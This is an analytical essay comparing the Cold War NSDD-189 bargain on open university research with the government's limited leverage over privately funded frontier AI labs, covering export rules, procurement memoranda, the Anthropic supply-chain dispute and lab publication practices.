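# The Cold War bargain on fundamental research and privately funded frontier AI labs

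## What the Cold War bargain was and whom it covered

In the early 1980s, the US government and American universities disagreed over how far the government could restrict science for national security. By 1985 they had settled on a rule that government-funded university research stays open unless an agency classifies it. Classifying research means marking it secret under an executive order or a statute and limiting access to people with a security clearance. President Ronald Reagan stated the rule in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), signed on 21 September 1985. The directive built on the work of a 1982 National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a 2006 Congressional Research Service report, still described the directive as federal policy.

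The Cold War bargain grew out of a dispute about university laboratories. But much of the work on the most capable general-purpose AI models now takes place in private companies called frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These labs produce model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without paying to train it. They also develop training methods, meaning the algorithms, data recipes and engineering know-how used to produce the weights. These methods would help a competitor build its own model. The labs' staff also produce research findings, both about AI and about other fields to which they apply the models.

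Governments worry about the spread of frontier AI because a model sold to customers may also be useful to a foreign army or intelligence service, and because copying the work costs far less than doing it. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) warns that potential adversaries are trying to steal American intellectual property, sensitive data and emerging technologies. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the president directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. Officials made a similar complaint about the Soviet Union more than forty years ago.

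### Soviet gains and withdrawn papers

During the détente of the 1970s, the United States opened trade and scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. The two governments signed eleven science and technology agreements between 1972 and 1974. Wallerstein (1982) writes in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* that much of the new trade involved dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, such as computer hardware and machinery for grinding ball bearings. In 1976 a Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that export controls should focus more on design and manufacturing know-how and less on finished products. That advice drew scientists into export control, because people carry know-how with them.

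According to Physics Today, the first open scientific meeting to be affected was a small symposium on magnetic bubble memories in February 1980. Days before it began, the Commerce Department told the organisers that talking to foreign nationals inside the United States counted as exporting technical data. This apparently meant that every talk needed an export licence, and that going ahead without one could bring up to ten years in prison. The organisers withdrew their invitations to scientists from Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union. *National Security Controls and Scientific Information* (Relyea, 1982) reports that the department let Chinese scientists attend if they signed a promise not to pass on what they learned to nationals of 18 countries, including China.

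In February 1981 the presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California wrote to three cabinet secretaries to protest attempts to apply export rules to teaching and research. Their letter appears in the Corson panel's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). They wrote that, as the government read the rules, a professor could not lecture on some subjects with foreign students in the room. They added that most universities had concluded that classified research was incompatible with their purposes, and warned that most of their scientists would sooner change fields than work under such constraints.

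William Casey, the director of the CIA, stated the officials' grievance in a March 1982 interview that Relyea quotes. He said that Soviet strategic advances depended on Western technology "to a far greater degree than anybody ever dreamed of". The best-known episode of the dispute came that August, at a conference of optical engineers in San Diego. Physics Today reported that the night before it opened, the organisers received a Commerce Department telegram warning that some presentations might break export regulations. Corson, in *What price security?* (1983), put the number of papers that the Pentagon had withdrawn at nearly 150. A later list, the National Academies' *Restricted Classes and Conferences*, gives 100 out of 700. Corson expected many of the San Diego papers to be cleared for the published proceedings after all, which suggests that officials had not decided in advance what they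 needed to protect.

### The Corson panel's finding and its argument

By then the panel was at work. Academy and Defense Department officials had set it up in March 1982, and the department helped pay for it. Its 19 members included university presidents, technology executives, a former under secretary of defense and a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and signals intelligence service. The members held security clearances and received three secret briefings from intelligence officers. Six members with the highest clearance attended two more. The panel's conclusions about Soviet acquisitions therefore drew on secret intelligence as well as scientists' views of their own community.

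The National Academy of Sciences panel agreed with the administration that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology on a large scale and that a significant part of the loss had damaged national security. But it disagreed about how this happened, attributing the damaging losses to legal equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale by third parties abroad. The panel looked closely at the cases of critical loss, and nobody could show it a documented case directly caused by open scientific communication.

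This finding is narrower than it sounded in the press. *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks* (Hilts, 1982) reported in the Washington Post that the Academy could find no evidence of any damage from open scientific discussion. The panel's statement was limited to critical losses and documented cases. Its members thought that substantial information had no doubt passed to the Soviet Union through open science, and they warned that a lack of evidence did not imply a lack of Soviet intent.

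The panel also gave reasons why so much published science had done so little military harm, some of them specific to the period. Soviet weapons designers were conservative and slow to take up new ideas. Soviet military research was so compartmentalised that a finding which reached a Moscow physicist might never reach a missile designer. And a paper seldom conveys know-how, which people acquire by working alongside those who have it. The panel made an exception for fields where research merges into a production "recipe", which it thought should be protected. Its main example was microelectronics.

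From this the panel drew a general strategy that it called security by accomplishment, as opposed to security through secrecy. It argued that secrets do not last, because information leaks and other scientists eventually make the same discoveries. Its example was the atomic bomb, whose use revealed the most important secret to every physicist, that such a weapon could work. It also argued that secrecy slows the country that practices it. Fewer people check the results, so errors survive longer; researchers repeat one another's work; and good students avoid fields in which they cannot publish. It concluded that a country that stays ahead by discovering faster should accept some leaks to keep that speed. The panel cited the transistor, saying that the free circulation of results in the early 1950s had greatly accelerated American electronics and computing.

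The last step also depends on American industry turning new science into products faster than the Soviet Union could. The panel believed it would. In a footnote, however, it conceded that some people thought Soviet designers might bring new technology into use sooner because they redesigned their systems more often, and said it had not been able to investigate this. Relyea records another objection, from defenders of selective controls, who observed that the American economy had grown quickly during years of fairly strict secrecy, and that many of the most innovative corporations worked under government restrictions and also kept industrial secrets. That is a fair reply to anyone who holds that secrecy always prevents innovation. It is a weaker reply to the panel's case for universities, which was based on students and teaching as well as the rate of invention.

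The panel recommended no restrictions on the great majority of university research, basic or applied. It said agencies should consider classifying government-supported work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. For a small gray area of research that was sensitive enough to limit but not to classify, the panel preferred to set limits in the research contract rather than through export rules.

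### NSDD-189, clause by clause

The panel's report was not binding, and the restrictions continued. In early 1985, a Harvard study complained that prepublication review, in which a government body sees a manuscript before it is published, had spread to sponsored research with no bearing on national security. The Harvard Crimson published the study's opening pages as *The introduction to the Shattuck Report*. The White House science office spent two years resolving the matter and produced a short text addressed to the heads of federal agencies. The White House (1985) announced it on 27 September, with the stated goal of maintaining the free and open exchange of unclassified research.

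The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (NSDD-189, 1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers "ordinarily" publish and share widely with other scientists. It distinguishes this work from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results their owners ordinarily restrict for commercial or security reasons. The distinction depends on whether results are normally published, not on how abstract or dangerous the work is. The same experiment could therefore count as fundamental research for a team that normally publishes and as proprietary research for one that normally does not.

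The policy begins with the aim that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, the mechanism is classification. An agency that worries about a result must either put it through a formal procedure, in which someone has to make and defend a decision, or leave it alone. The White House went further than the Corson panel by dropping the panel's gray area between open and classified research. As Physics Today's *Making waves* (1987) observed, the directive allowed no shadings between the two.

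Third, each agency must determine whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant, contract or cooperative agreement. A university then knows what it is accepting and can decline, as many would. The San Diego researchers had no such choice, because the objections arrived after their work was finished and their talks were on the programme. The protection is incomplete, because agencies must also periodically review existing awards for potential classification, so a project that starts unclassified may be classified later.

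Finally, agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of federally funded fundamental research that remains unclassified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

Critics immediately focused on those closing words. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) described them as a loophole through which the administration could reassert control. The main evidence was a covering memorandum from Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. McFarlane reminded agencies that the policy "preserves the ability of the agencies to control unclassified information" under powers granted by Congress, and added nothing about the value of openness. In *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (Physics Today, 1985), Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the directive as a milestone but also noticed a second, subtler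 "out". He named the statutes behind the export rules for arms and dual-use goods.

The worry was reasonable. Officials had relied on export law when they intervened in the bubble memory meeting and again in San Diego. The directive forbade new restrictions but left in place the law that had started the dispute. Branscomb thought everything would depend on how the Commerce Department redrafted its regulations. The exception turned out to be narrower than the critics feared, at least for published science. By 2006, the Congressional Research Service reported, neither set of export rules applied to sharing fundamental research results, so long as no government body reviewed them before publication.

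Congress can still use the clause, and recently it has. AAU, an association of leading research universities, lists provisions of the annual defence acts that bar Defense Department money from universities that conduct fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions. The act for fiscal year 2025 contains one such ban, and the 2026 act extends the restrictions. These restrictions do not require the research to be classified. A presidential directive governs what agencies do on their own authority and does not limit Congress.

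### What each side gave and received

Nobody signed a contract, and "bargain" is a description of the outcome. Still, both sides gave something up.

The government gave up the informal methods of the preceding five years, such as the late telegram and the secrecy condition attached to an unclassified grant, but kept the power to classify work it paid for. In return, it kept the services of research universities, which it could not easily replace. They accounted for less than a tenth of the country's spending on research and development, by the National Academy of Sciences panel's figures, but for more than half of its basic research, and they trained almost all of its scientists and engineers. Washington had chosen this arrangement after the Second World War, when it decided to finance discovery in universities rather than mainly in its own laboratories.

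The universities conceded that power, along with the periodic review of their grants. They received federal money for open research, a rule they could know in advance, and the right to refuse classified projects. Their bargaining strength came from the five presidents' 1981 threat that good scientists would leave a field if the government closed it.

Mitchel Wallerstein, who had staffed the Academy's Corson panel and later ran technology security policy at the Pentagon, thought the terms favored universities. In *Remarks for the NAS/CSIS Meeting on "Scientific Openness and National Security"* (2003), he complained that universities had "sought to have it both ways" by taking large sums of public money while resisting codes of conduct or any other responsibility for what foreign students did with their training. The text of NSDD-189 partly supports him, since it imposes duties only on federal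 agencies, not on universities.

### The limits written into the settlement

Industry was peripheral to the bargain by design. The panel's terms of reference, which the National Academy of Sciences printed in the report's preface, state in brackets that "the proprietary concerns of industry will not be considered". The same terms suggest artificial intelligence, cryptology and high-speed integrated circuits as fields the panel might study. In 1982 it was natural to see AI as an open science at risk from government secrecy.

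In its report, the National Academy of Sciences panel said it focused on universities because restrictions on communication have "categorically different implications" for them than for companies or government laboratories. Only universities combine research with degree teaching, so damage to their research also harms the next generation of scientists. Universities had also never built the access controls that other research institutions used to protect proprietary or classified information. The panel concentrated its conclusions on government-funded research because security concerns were most likely to arise there.

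Neither reason applies to a frontier lab, which grants no degrees and already has commercial grounds for controlling who sees its work. The reassuring finding about leakage doesn't apply either, because it concerned papers, conferences and visiting scholars. Anyone who wants the unpublished weights of a company's model has to steal or buy them, and the panel thought serious losses had occurred through theft and illicit trade, among other channels.

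Corson wrote in 1983 that much of the report applied equally to basic research in industry and that export rules should treat industrial and university laboratories in exactly the same way. But he acknowledged important questions about industry that the panel had "not addressed at all", such as how to handle communication inside a multinational company with laboratories abroad. He thought this might be the most important question of all for many people, and that a new group with a different membership should take it up.

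Branscomb read the directive more generously, arguing in Physics Today that in principle it also covered fundamental, non-proprietary research in corporate laboratories, because the definition depends on the kind of research and not on the setting. The text partly supports him. The opening aspiration isn't limited by source of funds, so a company that publishes its results can argue that its work falls within the spirit of the policy. But the purpose clause, the classification rule and the ban on other restrictions all refer to federally funded research, so they don't protect research that a company pays for itself. If the company also keeps its results to itself, its research falls outside the definition as well.

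Privately funded researchers needed no bargain. Relyea noted that they had generally been free to publish what they liked, apart from a few statutes that reach private information, chiefly on nuclear matters, patent applications and exports. The Corson panel saw that privately funded research was growing. Commercial interests were already paying for much of the work in microelectronics, robotics and cryptography, and in some dual-use fields, the National Academy of Sciences report says, "the government has lost its past monopoly on new knowledge". The panel inferred that the traditional safeguards, classification and conditions in research contracts, might no longer be enough. But its own remedies relied on the same two safeguards, because the panel had limited those remedies to research that the government paid for.

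The settlement therefore depends on three assumptions. The first is that federal money pays for the work, which gives officials a contract in which to set terms and researchers a reason to accept them. The second is that the results are publishable and researchers want to publish them, so that science stays open if the government doesn't interfere. The third is that officials can clearly define which projects are secret, preferably before the work begins. A frontier lab may meet one of these assumptions without meeting the others.

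## Federal funding as the lever, and what remains without it

Federal money gave officials their means of control because they could set terms during the process of making a grant. Under NSDD-189, an agency that plans to fund university research on chip design, for example, must first decide whether to classify the work. It then offers either a classified contract, which the university can refuse, or an open award.

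Federal research awards carry conditions. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, expects grant holders to report results they believe could damage national security. Agencies also turn down applicants with certain ties to adversarial governments, and can bar people who lie about such ties from further funding. An agency can stop paying a university that breaks the terms of its award.

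None of this happens without an award. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, a former White House official for research security observes that the government's main method of controlling ideas takes effect only after it has a legal relationship with the researcher and the researcher's institution. A company that pays for its own training run doesn't apply to an agency, so no official has to decide by a deadline whether the work should be secret. The government also has no contract in which to set conditions and no payments to stop. Officials may first learn of the work when the company announces a product.

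Refusing money is also a weak sanction when somebody else will pay. According to the Federation of American Scientists article, a rejected applicant still has the idea and can take it to another backer. Its example is Erdal Arıkan, who returned to Turkey because he lacked American support. The Chinese company Huawei later used his polar codes in 5G networks. The example is weaker than it seems, because Arıkan had published the codes and Huawei could have read them wherever he worked. But the general point still applies to frontier labs, which have no shortage of backers.

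The mechanism has a gap even for universities. Neither the NSF nor the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, has an official with the authority to classify new information as secret. They have to refer a worrying result to another agency, and the former official, who worked on the policy, has heard second-hand that such reviews almost never take place. The Defense and Energy Departments have their own classifying officials, so the decision that NSDD-189 requires before an award probably means more there than at the NSF.

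### Who pays for research now

In the early Cold War, the federal government funded nearly two-thirds of the country's research and development (R&D), according to the national security website War on the Rocks. Federal R&D funding peaked at 1.86% of GDP in 1964, when business funding was still below 1%, according to NCSES, the statistical office within the NSF. Business overtook the federal government in the 1980s, according to NSF's *New report shows that business R&D funding dominates the U.S. R&D enterprise*. Reagan therefore signed the directive at about the time business was becoming the larger funder.

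The latest official estimates, in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, put total spending for 2024 at $792 billion in 2017 dollars. Business funded $592 billion of that, or 75%, and the federal government $148 billion, or 19%. The same source shows who spent the federal money, in billions of 2017 dollars:

| Federal R&D money spent by | 1964 | 1985 | 2024 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
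| Companies | 44.6 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Universities and colleges | 6.1 | 12.6 | 45.6 |
| Federal laboratories and research centres | 26.2 | 37.8 | 63.7 |
| Others | 1.5 | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Total | 78.4 | 103.6 | 148.2 |

Companies spent more than half of all federal R&D money in 1964 and almost half in 1985, but less than a fifth by 2024. Federal money for universities more than tripled in real terms between 1985 and 2024. Agencies can therefore use much more money to set terms for universities than they could when the bargain was struck, and much less to set terms for companies.

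The change is smaller for research than for product development. Business funded 50% of U.S. research in 2022 and the federal government funded 34%, according to NCSES's *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022*, which excludes development. In 2010, the federal government funded 45% and business 38%. The federal government remains the largest funder of basic research, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

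Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits industry with over 90% of notable AI models. Quartz, reporting on the same index, puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. There is no equally clear figure for government spending on AI, because NCSES breaks down its national totals by type of work, funder and performer, not by technology. But federal R&D funding across all fields was roughly $186 billion in 2024, in 2024 dollars. The comparison is loose, since private investment also pays for buildings, chips and sales staff. Even so, an agency would have to spend a very large part of its budget for a grant to matter much to a frontier lab.

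### Computing, sites, laboratories and shares

The government has other things to offer. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged that the latest shift in AI had taken place "mostly outside of Government" and gave agencies several ways to respond. One was the National AI Research Resource, a pilot project to share public computing power and data with universities, nonprofits and independent researchers who would otherwise lack them. A frontier lab already has far more computing power than most of these users, so access to a public pool gives officials little leverage over it.

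Government data might be a better incentive, because a company cannot buy intelligence files or weapons records elsewhere. But so far the government has mostly planned to share such data among its own agencies.

Biden also told officials to speed up permits, approvals and incentives for data centres and the power lines that serve them. Like a grant, a permit or a lease of federal land can carry terms, because the company has to apply and an official has to decide. A lease could require guards, vetted staff or protection against theft of model weights. But these terms would cover only the site, and a company that disliked them could build on private land. An administration that wants more data centres quickly to compete with China will also find it hard to threaten to refuse an application.

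Joint work between an AI company and a national laboratory comes closest to the old mechanism. The two sides sign an agreement before they start, and the Energy Department, which owns most of the national laboratories, can classify information itself. President Donald Trump has told the department to work with private and other partners to develop AI for national security through its Genesis Mission, a programme for applying AI to science. The terms of such a partnership would apply to the joint project but not to the company's other research.

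Owning shares in the labs would extend the government's influence further. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reported that Trump said on 5 June that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public a stake. Senior officials had already held preliminary talks with companies about buying shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to be paid in stock. A shareholder with a stake that large could vote on directors and press for information about research that no agency had paid for.

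The AI critic Gary Marcus objected that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company that the US government partly owned, and compared this to American distrust of Huawei. Owning shares also gives a government a reason to be lenient about sales that its security officials might want to stop, because it profits when the company sells more.

### What NSPM-11 asks of vendors

The administration has done the most through procurement. On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt commercial AI faster and set terms for the companies that supply it. He also rescinded Biden's memorandum.

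The central demand limits what a company can do to an AI system after selling it. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block the use of a system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters more for AI than for most equipment because the vendor often runs the model on its own servers and can update it or restrict its answers at any time.

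Trump backed the demand by ordering agency heads to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency that cannot do without such a company may grant a waiver of up to one year, and its head must report the waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. Agencies also have 120 days to revise their purchasing so they can buy the most advanced models quickly from several vendors, which would make any one vendor easier to drop.

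The memorandum's approach to theft is much softer. Within 120 days, defence, energy and intelligence officials must develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI technologies. One danger it names is malicious distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a rival's model. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* links this to White House complaints that Chinese labs had sent millions of queries to American models to copy their abilities.

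Companies that join may receive threat intelligence, help vetting staff, joint exercises in attacking their models, and better physical and digital security for their data centres. The government may also do security research with them that they could not do alone. The public text contains no penalty for declining beyond the loss of this help. The government therefore bargains hardest over whether its own forces can use a model, while its help in protecting that model from foreign spies is optional.

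The public text also places no limits on what a vendor's researchers may publish. There may be further requirements in the classified annex that Trump called for. Lawyers writing on the legal news site Mondaq expect agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements, which is how the policies would bind a company.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Trump issued the memorandum a few months after the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The dispute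 reversed the roles of the 1980s, when universities objected to conditions the government put on research.

After the talks failed, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. That label lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Yet he also said that the company would go on serving the department, which could not immediately do without it, for up to six months. The law firm Wiley noted this tension in Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

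The department could have wound down the contract in the ordinary way. Instead, it used a rarely invoked supply chain law, as the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog Notice & Comment observes. It also relied on a second statute, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record for its actions "slim". She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

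A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

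The department meanwhile found other suppliers. Its technology chief said in September that 90% of its classified AI work had already left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow. The move took slightly longer than the six months Hegseth had allowed.

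Anthropic says the designation that followed its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the Pentagon contract was worth. Most of the pressure therefore came from the effect on its other customers. The company still kept its two restrictions, and many federal agencies went on using Claude in some way (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

On this record, the government lacked the leverage to make Anthropic change its terms, but it could replace the company because others were willing to sell. If all the leading labs had insisted on the same two restrictions, the department would have had to choose between accepting them and using weaker models.

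In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier on which military operations depend cannot also keep control over lawful uses of its product. Anthropic counters that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

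Thayer's argument is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on non-military work. Judge Lin blocked an order to do so. If her ruling stands, the government can still choose its suppliers, but it will be harder for it to pressure a company through that company's other customers.

### How far contract conditions reach

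Frontier labs now do a good deal of government work, and the old mechanism still operates there. The Pentagon runs classified tasks on commercial models, and Vincent describes versions that companies have tuned for military use. Before signing a contract for such a version, the Pentagon can decide what must be secret. It can also require cleared staff and secure buildings, insist on notice before any change, and withhold payment if the company does not comply. A lab that adapts a model with classified data is in much the same position as a university that accepts a classified contract.

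But the military version is usually an adaptation of a general model that the lab trained with private money and sells to customers around the world. A contract can protect the copy on the Pentagon's servers, but a thief can try to steal the copy in the company's own data centre. The contract also can't secure the training methods, because the lab developed them for all its products and its staff still know them when they change jobs. And a contract for a finished model doesn't ordinarily give an agency a say in which findings the lab publishes or which projects it starts next.

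An agency could try to close the gap by requiring a company to protect all its models before it can sell any of them to the government. NSPM-11 already moves in this direction by requiring agencies to consider a company's pattern of conduct when deciding whether to terminate a contract. A legal article on Mondaq points to another possible route, Trump's plan for a reserve of AI experts from outside government, and raises the question of whether taking part might become an unspoken expectation for companies that want Pentagon business.

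Company-wide terms of this kind would work only if government business were worth more to a lab than the freedom it had to give up. Anthropic's $200 million contract was less than a thousandth of a year's private investment in American AI. A lab that loses a government contract still has its investors and other customers, whereas a university scientist who lost an NSF grant in 1985 had few comparable sources of funding. The threat of losing a contract would not affect a lab that has never sold to the government.

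## What frontier labs publish and what they keep

When a lab has no government contract, its legal position depends heavily on what it chooses to publish. NSDD-189 protects only federally funded work, but the Commerce Department wrote the directive's definition of fundamental research into its export rules, where it applies to everyone, including companies that have never received a grant.

### The publication test in the export rules

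The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover exports of dual-use goods, software and technical information. Whether something "subject to the EAR" needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user. Published research is not subject to the EAR, so researchers can send it abroad without asking the Commerce Department.

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets the basic test. Unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Library copies, talks at open conferences and files on public websites all count. A manuscript also counts when its author sends it to a foreign co-author or journal editor, intending to make it public if the journal accepts it.

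A companion section from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, covers unpublished results. They are exempt if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics and produce results that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The exemption applies only if the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

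BIS settled on that last clause in 2016. According to the Federal Register's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the bureau had first proposed NSDD-189's definition, along with a shorter alternative that described the research as "non-proprietary". Twenty commenters objected to that word, most because they found it vague. The replacement bases the test on what the researchers agreed to, which a lawyer can look up.

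The bureau also merged its separate provisions for universities, federal laboratories and businesses. It still presumes that university research is fundamental, but the presumption doesn't protect work that fails the test. Companies could already qualify under the older rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) treated corporate research as fundamental once the company's scientists were free to publish it, and to the extent that they were. Branscomb had argued in 1985 that corporate laboratories could do fundamental research, and his view prevailed in export law.

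A company gives up the exemption when it decides to keep results proprietary. Any technology or software in those results that is within the scope of the EAR then becomes subject to the rules. A brief delay to protect a patent doesn't end the exemption, nor does a sponsor's check that the authors haven't revealed confidential information the sponsor gave them. But an employer's limits on publication do affect whether research is exempt, according to *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, the official questions and answers that once accompanied the rules.

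The fundamental research exemption covers a university scientist with an open grant from the first day of the project. If a lab employee needs the company's permission to publish, the exemption probably applies only once the company gives permission, because it returns when the restrictions end.

One commenter on the bureau's 2015 draft of these rules argued that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it had funded, which is how many universities understood the bargain. The bureau replied in the final version that this was incorrect, because it can also control unclassified technology if the research doesn't meet the test.

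### Four outputs of one lab

Suppose a lab in one year produces a paper on model safety, a new training method, a large model it sells access to, and a smaller model it gives away.

A safety paper counts as published as soon as the lab posts it. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat research intended for publication as fundamental whether or not a journal accepts it. The exemption covers only what the lab discloses, so any code or training details left out of the paper remain proprietary.

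The lab's decision to keep the training method as a trade secret is enough to bring it within the export rules, however academic the underlying work. If the method were on the list of controlled technology, explaining it to a foreign engineer in the lab's California office could count as a "deemed export" and require a licence.

The weights of the large model do not qualify either. Customers can pay to use the model, and the regulation accepts subscriptions as a form of publication, but only for the information that subscribers obtain. Chatbot subscribers get answers but not the weights, which stay on the company's servers.

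The weights of the smaller model do qualify, on the most natural reading. Neither section mentions weights, but a file that anyone can download and pass on fits the definition of published technology or software. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models this way in 2025. Copyright doesn't void the exemption, although a licence that forbade users to share the file might. If the training method behind the open model stays secret, it remains subject to the rules.

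A lab can therefore take a set of weights out of the export rules by uploading it. This is an odd result for a security rule, because the lab can't reverse the upload. One commenter on the 2015 draft called Internet posting a "loophole" and another warned of deliberate abuse, but BIS kept the provision. The Commerce Department has made exceptions to the provision for certain encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a gun, and it could amend the rule to add one for weights. The definition doesn't settle what happens if a thief posts the weights, and BIS leaves such cases to other laws.

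The distinction has had little practical effect on most AI software so far. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) found that existing software controls were aimed only at niche closed-weight systems.

### How much the labs disclose

OpenAI described its early language models in some detail. It stopped in March 2023 with the "GPT-4 Technical Report", which omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had tightened internal review and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. During such an embargo, the work would probably fall outside the export exemption because its authors aren't free to publish it, and would qualify again afterwards.

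The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the broadest measure of what AI developers disclose. It scores them on 100 items, such as training data, computing power and how customers use the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, because the researchers revised the questions and added companies. Those changes are a less convincing explanation for the low scores on training data and computing power, which competitors would most like to know about.

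The index measures what companies disclose about their products, so a company can publish many papers and still score badly. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined the papers themselves. From 9,439 generative AI papers dated January 2020 to March 2025, it selected 1,178 on safety and reliability and compared the work of five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with that of six universities. The companies increasingly studied alignment and testing before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias. The study shows that frontier labs still publish research, though the subjects they choose differ from what outsiders might want to know about. It can't show how many papers the companies suppressed.

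### Findings without the model

The labs now often release a finding while withholding both the model that produced it and the method that produced the model. The clearest examples are in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) described ten results on problems that had resisted progress for at least a decade. The model behind them was not yet public. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

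In September OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, which implies progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

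The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. The mistake invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A mathematician can find this kind of mistake from the manuscript, without access to the model.

When a paper comes with a Lean version, a computer can do most of the checking, and a person needs to confirm only that the formal statement matches the problem. Constantin reported that many of the proofs came with a Lean version but not all, so the rest need human readers. OpenAI conceded that some results without a formal version could have issues and promised to fix them quickly. It keeps every earlier version public.

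Outsiders can't check how the results came about. They can't run the model again, confirm that one prompt was enough, study the thousands of failed attempts, or tell which part of the training made the results possible. OpenAI gave the average computing time per result, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

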